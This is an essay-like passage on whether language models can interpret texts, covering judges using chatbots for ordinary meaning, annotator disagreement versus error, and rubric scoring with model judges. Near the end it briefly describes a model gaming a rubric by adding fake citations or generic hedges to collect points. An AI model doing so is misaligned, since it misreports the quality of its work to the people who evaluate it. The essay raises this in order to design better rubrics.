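In *Do LLMs dream of antique hermeneutics?*, Dörpinghaus and Tiemann (2025) tested whether models can apply methods of interpretation from theology, philosophy, literary study and sociology. They gave four older models a biblical passage (Acts 8:1–25), Schiller's "Ode to Joy", part of Kant's essay on enlightenment and the greeting "Good evening, ladies and gentlemen". Each model tried ten times to divide a text into sections and count the people in it.

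The results varied with the model, the prompt and the language. ChatGPT-4 typically divided the German text of Acts into 21 sections and the English text into ten. When the prompt included an example, the number of German sections fell to five. Dörpinghaus and Tiemann conclude that the models do not follow coherent methods of interpretation.

That conclusion goes beyond the experiment, because they never asked the models to read Acts as Calvin or a liberation theologian would. Careful readers could also divide the passage differently, since it contains three stories and many smaller scenes. The counts of people are more worrying, because ChatGPT-4 typically found 27 in German and 13 in English, and translation does not change how many people are in a story.

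## Judging a reading of a legal text

Judges inherit rules for reading, as religious scholars do, but they also have to settle disputes. A critic can accept both of two readings of *The Sick Rose*, but a judge who finds two readings of a contract equally good must still choose one, and somebody loses money or liberty as a result.

### What limits a legal reading

James Snell, a landscaper in Alabama, sank a trampoline into a family's backyard. He dug a pit, built retaining walls and capped them with wood. A girl later fell off the trampoline and, according to her father's lawsuit, hit her face on the wood. Snell's insurer refused to defend him because his policy covered only injuries arising from "landscaping". A federal appeals court sided with the insurer in *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (Branch, 2024).

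Any reading had to start from the words of the policy, but the policy did not define "landscaping". When the words allow more than one reading, lawyers turn to *canons of construction*, conventional presumptions about legal language. Under one canon, a general word at the end of a list covers only things like those before it. If a park bans "cars, motorcycles and other vehicles", a judge may conclude that prams are allowed. Such a canon is partly a claim about how people write, so it could be wrong. *Speaking of Language* (2026) describes ongoing work comparing canons with real usage.

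Precedent can rule out the reading a judge prefers. An Alabama statute requires courts to read an insurance contract as modified by any "application which is a part of the policy". In a concurring opinion in Snell's case, Judge Kevin Newsom (2024) thought the missing comma before "which" was a strong sign that an application counts only if it has become part of the policy. But the Alabama Supreme Court had already held that every application counts, and Newsom accepted that the panel was "stuck with that interpretation, even if erroneous".

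The court decided the case on that precedent. Snell had ticked "No" on his application when asked whether he built or installed recreational or playground equipment, so the court never had to settle whether his trampoline was landscaping.

Judges also consider what a provision is for, though they disagree about how far its purpose may override its words. The question on Snell's form let the insurer add cover for playground work and adjust the price. A reading that gave Snell the cover anyway would have defeated that purpose.

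Finally, judges have to give reasons, so that the loser can challenge them and later courts can follow them. Newsom admits that the project didn't look like landscaping to him in photographs, but he could not explain why and refused to decide on instinct. His hunch may well have been right, but it would not have been a legal reading until he could support it.

All these limits depend on the jurisdiction, so a chatbot can mislead people without inventing any law. *Beyond Hallucination* gives the example of a newcomer to Brussels from outside the EU who asks whether an integration course is compulsory. The answers in English, French and Dutch described the user's obligations differently.

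### Hart's clear and doubtful cases

The English philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard example of a doubtful legal word in a 1958 article. A rule forbids people to take a vehicle into the park. It plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called the clear cases the *core* of the word's meaning and the doubtful ones its *penumbra*. Judges apply the rule in core cases, but they cannot decide penumbral cases from the word alone, so they have to make a choice and defend it by the rule's aims.

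On this account, a judge who denies that a car is a vehicle gives an illegitimate reading. So does a judge who claims that the word "vehicle" alone settles whether roller skates count, because that judge presents a choice as something found in the text. Chatbots are prone to the second error, which is part of what *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) calls "ambiguity collapse".

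Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, objected that even the core depends on purpose. Suppose a group wants to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is far from clear that the rule forbids the memorial. Hart later conceded that an agreed purpose can give a word a different meaning in a rule than it has elsewhere. This preserves the distinction between clear and doubtful cases, but the ordinary meaning of "vehicle" is not enough to identify the clear ones.

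### Dworkin's two tests

Ronald Dworkin, an American philosopher of law, denied that existing law leaves hard cases unsettled and that judges must therefore make new law to decide them. In *Law's Empire* (1986) he compared a judge to a novelist who must write the next chapter of a book that other people began. A reading must first *fit* enough of the existing statutes and decisions to count as a continuation of them. If several readings fit, the judge should choose the one that gives the law its best moral *justification*.

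One of Dworkin's examples is *Riggs v. Palmer*, decided in New York in 1889. Elmer Palmer had poisoned his grandfather to secure what he had been left in the will. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused him the inheritance on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Dworkin thought the court was interpreting the law, because the principle already explained other parts of it.

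Dworkin would reject a reading that hardly any past law supports, even if it were just. He would also reject one that fits past law but makes the law morally worse than a rival that fits equally well. Neither mistake is necessarily fabrication, but a chatbot would fabricate if it defended a new principle by falsely claiming that earlier courts had relied on it.

A sceptic can object that fit and justice have no common scale, so judges can lower the standard of fit until it admits the reading their politics favour. Dworkin replies that judges must hold a settled view of how much fit is enough, and that this view restrains their politics. That works for a judge with a long record, because critics can compare the judge's decisions, but it is less reassuring about a single answer from a chatbot.

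### The ordinary meaning of "landscaping"

Many American judges are *textualists*, who read a statute according to what its words would mean to an ordinary reader. They use *ordinary-meaning analysis*, which gives words their everyday sense unless the context indicates a technical one. How people ordinarily understand a word is partly a question of fact, and judges have tried to answer it with dictionaries, large collections of text and surveys. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested from the bench that polling 100 ordinary people would probably be the most useful method.

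Newsom first consulted dictionaries, but found no workable test for landscaping in them. A test that required improvements to be natural would exclude walkways and accent lights, and one that required them to be decorative would exclude regrading a yard to keep water out of the basement, which Newsom had once done and considered landscaping.

He had a clerk ask ChatGPT, "on a lark", for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". ChatGPT described altering the visible features of land "for aesthetic or practical purposes" and gave examples including paths, fences and water features. When asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping, it answered yes. Google's Bard answered that this depended on whether one defined the word broadly or narrowly, and that there was no right or wrong answer.

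Newsom supports consulting language models mainly because they learn from an enormous range of ordinary writing, from novels to comment threads, and so can predict how people use words. He adds that they take account of context and cost little. He thinks a judge who publishes every question and answer, as he did, is more open than one who picks a dictionary definition without explaining why.

He warns that models make things up, that they miss speech that never reaches the internet, and that lawyers might shop around for a model or a prompt that suits them. When he asked about "toboggan", ChatGPT gave only the sled, not the woolly hat that the word also means in the American South. He recommends varying the prompts, using several models and reporting the range of answers. He also came to think his trampoline question was a mistake, because models should help with what a word means, not with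 applying it to the facts. He calls his position a "pretty firm 'maybe'" and insists that no judge should simply adopt a model's answer.

Newsom's suggestion that hallucination matters less for ordinary meaning than for questions with a specific answer is doubtful. Anyone can detect an invented case by looking it up, but there is no such way to check a false account of how people talk.

### Nine ways to ask one question

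In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on vast amounts of text is enough to make a model a good guide to ordinary meaning. They chose 14 openly available models of up to 70 billion parameters that had little or no further training except in following instructions, and added GPT-4 for comparison.

The questions came from 138 short scenarios about insurance claims. In one, Steve's policy covers "car accessories (while in or on the car)", and a minor accident damages his GPS. More than 1,300 American speakers of English had already judged the claims, with about 30 judgements for each.

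Every model answered nine versions of each question. One asked "yes or no?", another asked "no or yes?", and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, which sometimes contained a "not". Only 9 of the 2,070 model-scenario pairs produced the same verdict on all nine versions. In the plainest version, six models hardly varied their verdicts between scenarios, each giving the same one at least 92% of the time.

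These totals make GPT-4 look worse than it was. At least seven of its nine verdicts agreed on 125 of the 138 scenarios. In one version, the model had to say whether it disagreed that the customer was *not* covered, which would confuse many people too. The human participants never saw the nine versions. Still, when the researchers left out the four most troublesome versions, the verdicts were unanimous in only 33% of cases.

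Purushothama and colleagues then compared the models' probabilities with the share of people who thought each claim was covered, using *R*², the proportion of the variation in the human answers that a straight-line prediction from the model explains. GPT-4 did best, with 0.60 on the plainest version, and most models scored far lower. With a cut-off chosen to suit the human data, GPT-4 matched the majority on 83% of scenarios, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

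The prompt may partly explain the paper's example of a serious error by GPT-4. Belinda's policy covers damage from a "flow of water from an internal source". She fills her bathtub with paint to dip her scultpures, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Only 17% of people thought she was covered, while GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered". But the prompt told the model to consider only how people would understand "internal source", and a bathtub is an internal source. People were asked a more general question about the policy, and many presumably took into account that paint is not water.

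The study is good evidence against trusting a model just because it has read a lot, but weaker evidence about current chatbots, which have much more training of other kinds. In a 2026 follow-up, Petersen and colleagues found that GPT-5 with reasoning was fairly stable across wordings but still diverged from human judgements. More reasoning can even make a model's readings worse. *When Reasoning Becomes Overthinking* found that GPT-4.1 classified legal texts better than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read ambiguous terms too critically.

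### The case for asking a model

In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) showed that subtle changes to a prompt, which a judge might make by accident, can reverse a chatbot's answer. They advise judges not to ask a chatbot what a legal term means, but think it may help to ask it for arguments on both sides.

Scholars who favour asking models about meaning reply that the method can be improved. Engel and McAdams, in *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, ran each prompt 100 times and compared the distribution of answers with a survey in which more than 2,800 people had judged whether things such as bicycles and skateboards are vehicles. Miller (2025), in *Extraordinary Meaning*, proposes sorting large numbers of answers into categories to find what they have in common. Kruse (2026) had GPT-4o play individual participants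 in the vehicle survey and found no statistically significant difference between the simulated and real answers.

These methods are better than asking a single question, but a hundred runs measure the model's answers rather than the public's. Engel and McAdams also picked their best prompt by checking it against the survey, and a judge interpreting a new word would have no survey to check against. Kruse's result does not prove that the answers were the same, and the survey had been public since 2020, so GPT-4o may have learned about it in training. Kruse discusses that risk, but a survey conducted after the model was trained would be a more convincing test.

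Variation between a model's answers is also a poor measure of variation between people. In a second case, about whether a robber who threatens someone with a gun has "physically restrained" them, Newsom suggested that a model's fluctuating answers reflect everyday speech patterns, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Sequel Concurrence on AI Use in Legal Interpretation* (2024). Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco give reason to doubt this in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026). They asked 26 models and 500 people for 25 legally relevant quantities, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. (About half the people gave an ideal amount instead of a reasonable one.) The models' answers broadly matched people's but varied less. They also tended to favour governments and companies, and were closer to the answers of white, male, older and more educated people.

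Another reply is that AI should be compared with judges, not with perfection. Martínez (2025) found that GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of questions drawn from decided cases, and argued that courts do no better. This is reasonable, but a judge who consults GPT-4 still has no reliable sign of which answers are wrong.

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argued that no experiment can show whether a model interprets a legal text correctly, because there is no accessible ground truth for legal meaning. Arbel and Hoffman (2026) responded in *Generative Gap Filling* by trying to establish a ground truth for contracts. They hid a negotiated term in a real contract, described a situation where that term would matter, and asked readers to predict what the parties had written. Laypeople were right about half the time, twice the rate expected from chance.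 Experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time, and models 88%.

Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals and one-third from the wording of the particular contract. Accuracy was nearly perfect for commercially normal terms but about 60% for unusual ones. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote a contract to favour the other side, the predictions changed to match, so the models were not just repeating standard terms.

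This is strong evidence that a contract contains clues to its missing parts. It does not show that a model can find the right answer when the parties never agreed on one. Terms that people wrote down may also be easier to infer than terms they left out, perhaps because they could not agree on them. The experiment tests what two parties wrote, which may differ from a word's ordinary meaning and from a court's decision.

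### Usage, argument and prediction

A chatbot's answer about a legal text may be a report of how people use a word, an argument for one reading, or a prediction of what a court will hold. Snell's case shows why a judge should distinguish these. ChatGPT's "yes" may have been an accurate report of how people use "landscaping", but it would have been wrong as a prediction that Snell would win, because the court decided the case on the basis of his application form. Newsom's point about the comma was a respectable argument, but it would also have been a poor prediction, given what the Alabama Supreme Court had held.

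Suppose a city ordinance forbids people to "bring a vehicle into the park", and someone asks whether this applies to electric scooters. All the answers below are invented.

| Kind of claim | Acceptable answer | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| Report of usage | "People probably disagree about whether a scooter is a vehicle, but I have no survey to cite." | "In a national survey, 83% of people called a scooter a vehicle." No such survey exists. |
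| Argument | "The ban should cover scooters, because they can injure people on the paths." | "The ban covers scooters, because section 2 defines a vehicle as anything with a motor." Section 2 contains no definition. |
| Prediction | "A court would probably apply the ban, though I have found no decision on scooters." | "The state's highest court has already applied the ban to scooters." It has never heard such a case. |

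When a chatbot reports how a word is used, the judge should ask for the survey or collection of texts behind the report. A chatbot that claims to have counted the uses of "vehicle" in its training data has fabricated the count, unless it had a tool for searching those data. Waldon and colleagues call it a myth that chatbots can accurately summarise their own training data. Without outside evidence, the chatbot is guessing about usage and should say so.

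An argument for a reading of a legal text needs accurate quotations, a canon or precedent that the jurisdiction recognises, and a comparison with the best opposing argument. Agreement among models adds little support. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports that human examiners marking Thai bar-exam essays split between two coherent readings of the marking regulations on a point the regulations did not address, while none of the 26 models took the minority reading. That reading was still legitimate, and someone who consulted only models might never have learned of it.

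A prediction needs to be backed by the model's record of success on similar cases, preferably ones decided after its training ended. A prediction can be wrong without being fabricated, and good reasoning does not guarantee a correct one. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had GPT-5.4 forecast decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. Instructions written by experts produced more comprehensive reasoning but no more accurate forecasts. The human annotators barely agreed about which answers were comprehensive, so the improvement in reasoning is uncertain.

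Many answers mix the three kinds of claim in one sentence, such as "Scooters are vehicles in ordinary English, so you will be fined." The judge should separate the report of usage from the prediction and notice that no argument connects them. Even if most people call a scooter a vehicle, a court might hold that the ordinance was aimed only at cars.

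## Telling annotator disagreement from annotator error

When the Thai bar examiners split over the marking regulations, both sides had a coherent reading, so neither had made a mistake. But annotators also disagree because one of them was tired, misread the instructions or clicked the wrong box, and both kinds of disagreement look the same in a table of scores. *Human label variation* is disagreement among annotators that comes from real ambiguity or differing standpoints. An *annotation error* is a label given for an invalid reason, such as carelessness. Someone who confuses the two will either discard a sound minority reading or treat an error as a legitimate one.

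### What an agreement score leaves out

Researchers usually summarise disagreement as a single number. Krippendorff's alpha, which FaithBench used, compares the disagreement observed, *D*ₒ, with the disagreement expected by chance, *D*ₑ:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Suppose two readers decide whether the speakers of ten poems are sincere. They agree that four are sincere and four are not, but split on the other two, with each reader calling a different one sincere, so they disagree on 20% of the poems. If the same twenty answers were dealt out at random, they would disagree on about 53%, so alpha is 0.62. Alpha is the same whether those two poems are ambiguous or one reader ticked the wrong box twice, because the formula uses only the labels. No cut-off can therefore separate the two cases. For the same reason, the very low agreement on sarcasm and other indirect remarks, mentioned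 earlier, does not by itself show whether the cause is ambiguity or error.

A high agreement score can mislead too. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, describe a study that sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers focused on getting their coders to agree and ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The coders had applied the rules consistently, but few viewers would have accepted the result.

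The kind of claim being annotated gives a first clue to whether a disagreement is an error. If two people count the word "love" in a poem and get different totals, one of them has miscounted or they have different editions. Kraus and Kroll call this manifest content and treat disagreement about it as noise. The source of a disagreement is harder to find when the claim is interpretive. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the possible sources into the data, the task and the annotators, and warns that they interact. For example, annotators from different groups may read an ambiguous sentence differently. Finding the source requires asking the annotators why they chose their labels.

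### Reviewing the reasons in literary annotation

Gius and Jacke (2017), in *The Hermeneutic Profit of Annotation*, developed a way to tell disagreement from error while working on a project in which several people annotated the same short stories. They looked at the passages that had received conflicting labels and found four reasons for the conflicts, only one of which they consider a legitimate ground for disagreement.

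| Reason for the conflict | What to do about it |
|---|---|
| An annotator misread the passage | Correct the label |
| The definition of the category is deficient | Improve the definition and label again |
| The label depends on an earlier decision that annotators made differently | Bring that decision into the open |
| The passage is ambiguous | Keep both labels |

*A Unified Text Annotation Workflow for Diverse Goals* (Pagel, Reiter and colleagues) adds to the last row the condition that annotators should first check whether more context settles the matter.

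Two examples from the project show why the middle rows are easy to mistake for the last. In a story by Frank Wedekind, a character says that the others may expect him at an inn and that they will then travel on together. Some annotators marked this as a flash-forward and others did not. Gius, Jacke and colleagues write in *Beyond Pragmatics* that the usual definition of a flash-forward does not specify whether the events have to happen. The team decided that they do, so the label no longer applied to a trip that was only planned.

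The other example is a passage by Thomas Mann in which the narrator spends a whole night gazing into the dark and thinking about death. Some annotators called the narration very slow and others very fast. It is slow if thoughts don't count as events, because then nothing happens, and fast if they do, because Mann covers a night of them in a few sentences. Here the team accepted both labels, as long as each annotator recorded what they meant by an event.

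Calling the Mann case resolved is a little misleading, because both labels remain and they just no longer contradict each other. Similarly, two readers of *The Sick Rose* can differ without contradicting each other if one is asking what Blake meant and the other is asking what the poem supports. A judge should therefore check that two readers are asking the same question before treating their disagreement as evidence of ambiguity.

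The first row is the weak point, because deciding whether a colleague misread a passage or found a second meaning in it is itself an interpretation. If the team settles the question by discussion, the most confident person may win.

### VariErr

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VARIERR NLI*, let annotators judge their own mistakes instead. They used natural language inference, the task behind the early faithfulness metrics, with the labels "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral" (neither of the two). They expected plenty of disagreement because they took their 500 items from ChaosNLI, a collection on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

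1. Four annotators labelled every item independently. They were Master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers. They could choose several labels, but had to write a one-sentence explanation for each. This produced 1,933 label-explanation pairs.
2. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations for each item, without names and with their own mixed in. They judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, which came to 7,732 judgements.
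3. An explanation counted as *self-validated* if its author now approved it, and as *peer-validated* if at least two of the other three annotators did.
4. A label was an error on a given item if none of the people who had chosen it approved their own explanation for it.

The reason for the last step is that an annotator with a real minority reading should still find it reasonable a month later, while one who misread the sentence should notice the mistake.

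In one item, newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each according to the first sentence, and can cost as much as $5 according to the second. Two annotators chose "neutral" because the first sentence gives only a lowest price. Another chose "contradiction" and explained, "The context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5." In the second round, this annotator rejected their own explanation, although two of the other three accepted it. The procedure therefore marks "contradiction" as an error, which is correct because a low minimum does not rule out a high maximum. A vote among the other three would have missed the error.

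The four annotators approved 89% of their own explanations. They had given 878 labels, counting each label once per item, and 129 of these (15%) turned out to be errors. (The paper also describes 188 of the 500 items as "self-identified as errors". This probably means that an annotator rejected at least one of their own explanations for each of those items. It cannot mean that each item had an erroneous label, since there were only 129 such labels.) Removing the errors lowered the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50, so much of the variation remained.

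Alpha, in a version that gives partial credit for overlapping sets of labels, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when only self-validated labels were kept, and to 0.69 when only peer-validated ones were kept. The 0.69 figure shows little, because removing labels that other people reject is bound to raise agreement. The rise to 0.50 is more informative, but the annotators could see everyone's explanations when they reconsidered their own, so some may have yielded to a better argument and others to a more popular one.

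### Finding the errors without a second round

Since the second round is expensive, Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested whether other methods could find the same errors. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious.

| Method | Errors among its top 100 labels |
|---|---|
| Random order | 15 |
| GPT-3.5, reading the explanations | 21 |
| Best detector based on how a small model learns each label | 24 |
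| Fewest votes from 100 crowd workers | 35 |
| Fewest votes from the four annotators | 42 |
| GPT-4, reading the explanations | 46 |
| Fewest approvals from peers | 47 |

GPT-4 nearly matches the peers in this table but did clearly worse over the whole ranking, with an average precision of 31.3% against 46.5%. The best result, 50.4%, came from ranking labels by the annotators' votes and breaking ties with the small-model detector. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one may well do better.

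When GPT-4 or the human methods wrongly flagged a label as an error, it was nearly always one of several valid labels for the item. The row for fewest votes shows that majority rule also flags valid labels. Of the 100 labels that looked most suspicious because hardly anyone had chosen them, 58 had at least one author who stood by them.

The wording of an item is also a weak guide to disagreement or error. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, tested whether words such as "not", "every" and "most" account for disagreement on 3,113 ChaosNLI items. These words explained only about 3% to 5% of the variation in disagreement. Among VariErr items with more than one label, 40% of those containing such words had at least one erroneous label, compared with 33% of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. All these items come from a collection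 chosen for disagreement, so the words might matter more in ordinary text.

### Splitting the variation into parts

In April 2026 Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed VariErr with a statistical model that estimates how much of the variation comes from the items, how much from the people, and how much from particular pairs of people. It predicts whether judge *k* will approve the explanation that author *i* wrote for item *j*:

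$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{approve}) = \alpha + A_i + J_k + T_j + P_{ik}$$

The logit converts a probability to a scale without upper or lower limits, so the effects can be added. *A* is how convincing the author's explanations generally are, *J* is how lenient the judge is, and *T* is how easy the item is. *P* is the interaction, which is large if a judge approves one author's explanations more often than the other terms predict.

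| Source | Estimated variance | Share of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 | 49% |
| Item | 0.94 | 40% |
| Author–judge pair | 0.23 | 10% |
| Author | 0.02 | 1% |

Chew and colleagues reason that most of the variation should come from difficult items if everyone is trying to find one shared answer, and from authors and pairs if people hold stable but different views of what is correct. They conclude that VariErr is closer to the second pattern.

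Their figures do not support this well. Authors and judge-author pairs together account for about a tenth of the variance, far less than the items. The largest part comes from the judges, but a judge who approves nearly everything may not interpret anything differently from the others. In four of the sixteen pairs, a person is judging their own explanations, and a habit of approving one's own work would show up as an interaction. With only four annotators, all the estimates are rough.

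A comparison elsewhere in the paper is better evidence. When the researchers defined an error as a departure from the consensus, the odds of an error were nine times higher on ambiguous items. When they defined it as an annotator rejecting their own explanation, the odds were about a third lower. The ninefold increase is partly built in, because the researchers used the annotations themselves to identify ambiguous items, but the decrease is harder to explain that way. Together, the results are what one would expect if many of the annotators who departed from the consensus had thought their readings through.

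### How much disagreement is error?

Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, report that over 30% of the examples in two preference datasets contain disagreement, and that fewer than 25% of those cases are pure annotation error. A preference dataset records which of two chatbot answers people prefer, and developers use it in training. These figures do not establish a general rule that three-quarters of disagreement is legitimate.

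*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports how often annotators disagreed in two datasets of paired answers. They disagreed on 39% of about 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24% of about 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2. The combined rate is about 31%, not counting pairs where everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference.

The second figure is less well supported. Zhang and colleagues examined samples of the disagreements by hand and found that over 75% were influenced by things such as the length of an answer, its complexity or a vague prompt. "Fewer than 25%" appears to be the remainder. But a disagreement can have several causes, as when an annotator who prefers short answers also clicks the wrong button, and the percentages for the ten causes in each dataset add up to about 160%.

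The "Errors" category, which covers 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 ones, refers to mistakes in the chatbots' answers that some annotators missed or took less seriously than others did. No category counts the annotators' own mistakes. The researchers also assigned the causes themselves and did not fully agree with one another about them (alpha was 0.68 for one dataset and 0.62 for the other). So the study shows that many disagreements have sensible causes, but it does not measure how many come from annotator error.

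Applying the figure to poems or statutes would be a mistake in any case. The most common cause of disagreement was length, at 38% and 44%, and disagreement about whether an answer is too long is not evidence that a text has two meanings.

### Ten readers of the rose

Suppose ten people read *The Sick Rose* and say what makes the worm's love destructive. Some have already seen a chatbot's answer. Five give one answer, four give another, and one gives a third.

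| Reading | Readers | Reason they give | After checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 5 | Blake calls the love "secret" | Valid |
| Broken promise | 4 | The worm "swore by dawn" to free the rose | Error, because the poem has no such line |
| Possession | 1 | The worm has "found out thy bed" | Valid |

A majority vote would keep only secrecy. A more generous rule, such as keeping any reading with at least two supporters, would wrongly include the broken promise and exclude possession. This mistake is visible in the annotators' reasons but not in their votes, because four people quote a line that they must have got from the chatbot.

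The judge should first compare every quotation with the poem, then return the reasons that pass to the readers without names. If the judge started with the second round of VariErr, the four readers might recognise their reason, remember the line and approve it again, and the label would count as valid.

A label can still be valid when the reason given for it is wrong. If one of the five had cited the nonexistent opening simile, that explanation would fail, but the word "secret" would still support the secrecy label.

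### Scoring a model against the split

Some researchers avoid choosing one correct label by comparing a model's answers with the whole spread of human answers. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, mention a common measure, the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the two sets of shares:

$$d(p,q) = \sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

It runs from 0 for a perfect match to 2 for no overlap. The ten readers' shares are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Suppose a model, asked the same question many times, answers "secrecy" 90% of the time, "broken promise" 10% and "possession" never:

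$$|0.5-0.9| + |0.4-0.1| + |0.1-0| = 0.8$$

This is a large distance. If the true shares in the population were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, a new group of ten readers, though a small sample, would miss them by only about 0.3 on average.

The score rightly penalises the model for putting too much weight on secrecy and missing possession. But it also penalises the model for repeating the invented promise less often than people did. When the model is compared with only the six readers whose reasons held up, its distance falls to 0.33. A second model that matched all the readers' proportions exactly would score a perfect 0, even though four in ten of its answers would rest on a line Blake never wrote. Its "secrecy" answers might also be unsound, because the measure compares only the labels, not the evidence given for them.

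Scoring a model against the distribution of annotators' labels corrects an unfairness in majority scoring, which counts a valid minority reading as an error. The choice of scoring method can greatly change a ranking. Bazaid and Zubiaga describe a 2023 contest in detecting sexist tweets in which the team that came first against single labels came 14th to 16th against the distribution.

Training a model on the distribution of annotators' labels may not teach it to recognise disagreement reliably. Bazaid and Zubiaga collected 6,731 YouTube comments in three Arabic dialects and had three native speakers of the relevant dialect judge whether each was sexist. They trained some models on the majority label and others on the proportion of votes, so that a comment with two votes out of three had a target of two-thirds. The models trained on proportions came closer to the annotators' judgements on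 disputed comments, but did worse on unanimous ones and could not reliably identify which comments were disputed. A model's 60–40 answer may therefore reflect a general tendency to give less certain answers rather than the detection of an ambiguity.

### Shared mistakes and outvoted experts

Reviewing reasons works best when only one person makes the mistake. If everyone makes the same mistake, there may be no disagreement to review, as with Fish's students and the blackboard. VariErr's test has a similar limit, because it measures whether people stand by their reasons, and people can stand by bad ones for years. Chew and colleagues concede that in their own analysis, two annotators may approve each other's work because both rely on the same shortcut, such as judging by how many words two sentences share, or because they learned from the same training examples. Chew and colleagues offer their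 results as evidence for human label variation, not proof of it.

They also note that a stable split may divide specialists from novices. Suppose ten people judge whether Elizabeth Bennet is being polite when she calls the walkers "charmingly grouped". Nine say yes, but the tenth says no because she recognizes an allusion to William Gilpin's advice on grouping cows in a picturesque scene. A majority vote would treat her answer as noise. If she explains the allusion in writing, the other nine can look it up, and some may change their minds. This works only when an expert can put the relevant knowledge into a sentence that others can check. A scholar who has studied an author for thirty years may be right to hear irony in a phrase but unable to persuade anyone else.

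Weber-Genzel and colleagues suggest that a few trained annotators are better than a crowd at exposing errors. Votes from four trained annotators found 42 errors in the top 100, while votes from 100 crowd workers found 35. However, the comparison favours the trained annotators, because their own later judgements defined what counted as an error.

A project that needs a single decision can still record the losing view. Xu and colleagues point to courts, which issue one binding ruling by majority but publish the dissenting opinions. They also mention *minority regret*, a measure of how much worse off a minority group is with the chosen result than with the one that would suit it best. For a reading of a poem, a recorded dissent is more useful than a number because a later reader can check the evidence behind it.

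The two rounds of VariErr took each annotator about 41 hours, or roughly 20 minutes per short item across all annotators, and a reading of a novel would take far longer. Reviewing only the items on which annotators split would save time but miss mistakes they all share, so the review should also include a random sample of the unanimous items, preferably with a specialist who took no part in the first round.

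## Scoring open-ended interpretations with rubrics and model judges

Few projects can afford to pay four trained people to review every answer twice. Most researchers instead write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for scoring an open-ended answer, and use a model judge to apply it. A badly written rubric will give credit only for the reading its author had in mind, and a weak judge can misapply even a well-written rubric.

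### A rubric that admits several readings

The simplest method is to compare each answer with one ideal answer. If the ideal answer for *The Sick Rose* explains the worm's love in terms of secrecy, an answer about possession will score badly, although the poem supports both. Multiple-choice tests such as KRISTEVA have the same weakness.

Removing the ideal answer altogether can also make the judge perform worse. *RAVEL* (2026), which tests models on writing tasks, compared a model judge's preferences with people's while removing parts of the judge's instructions. A good reference text helped most, improving the judge's performance by 36% on one task, while the rubric and the description of desired traits added 11% to 13.5%. For a poem, a sensible compromise is to give the judge several reference readings with their evidence, label them as examples, and write criteria that other readings can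 also meet.

Suppose the question is "What makes the worm's love destructive, judging by the poem alone?" A rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Cites details that are in the poem and bear on the claim | 0–2 |
| Explains how those details support the claim | 0–2 |
| Names another live reading and the evidence for it | 0–1 |
| Words the claim no more firmly than the evidence allows | 0–1 |
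| Invents a line, event or speaker | Veto |

Most rubrics have no veto. They add up weighted points, as *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

Here *x* is the question, *y* is the answer, *s* is the score on criterion *c*, and *w* is that criterion's weight. Three invented answers show what can go wrong:

| Answer | Evidence | Explanation | Alternative | Wording | Sum | With veto |
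|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The worm stands for secrecy", citing "secret" and "invisible" | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| The worm may want to own the rose, though secrecy also fits | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| The worm may have broken a promise, though secrecy also fits | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

The third answer quotes one real line and one invented one, "He swore by dawn to set thee free." If the rubric scores are simply added, it beats the secrecy answer, because its points for manner offset the forged quotation. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, observe that a sum can give the same reward to different patterns of verdicts. They replace the sum with a statistical model that estimates quality from the pattern. For fabrication, a veto is simpler and easier to explain than such a model.

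The veto is for inventions that the reading depends on. If the answer only gets the poem's date wrong in passing, a veto would be too harsh, and the judge can strike out the date, score the rest, and report the error beside the score.

The evidence criterion should count only details that someone has checked. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) warns that a system could satisfy a "provides citations" criterion by adding fake ones, though it does not measure how often this happens. The rubric should also require evidence for the alternative reading, or a model can earn that point by ending every answer with "other readings are possible".

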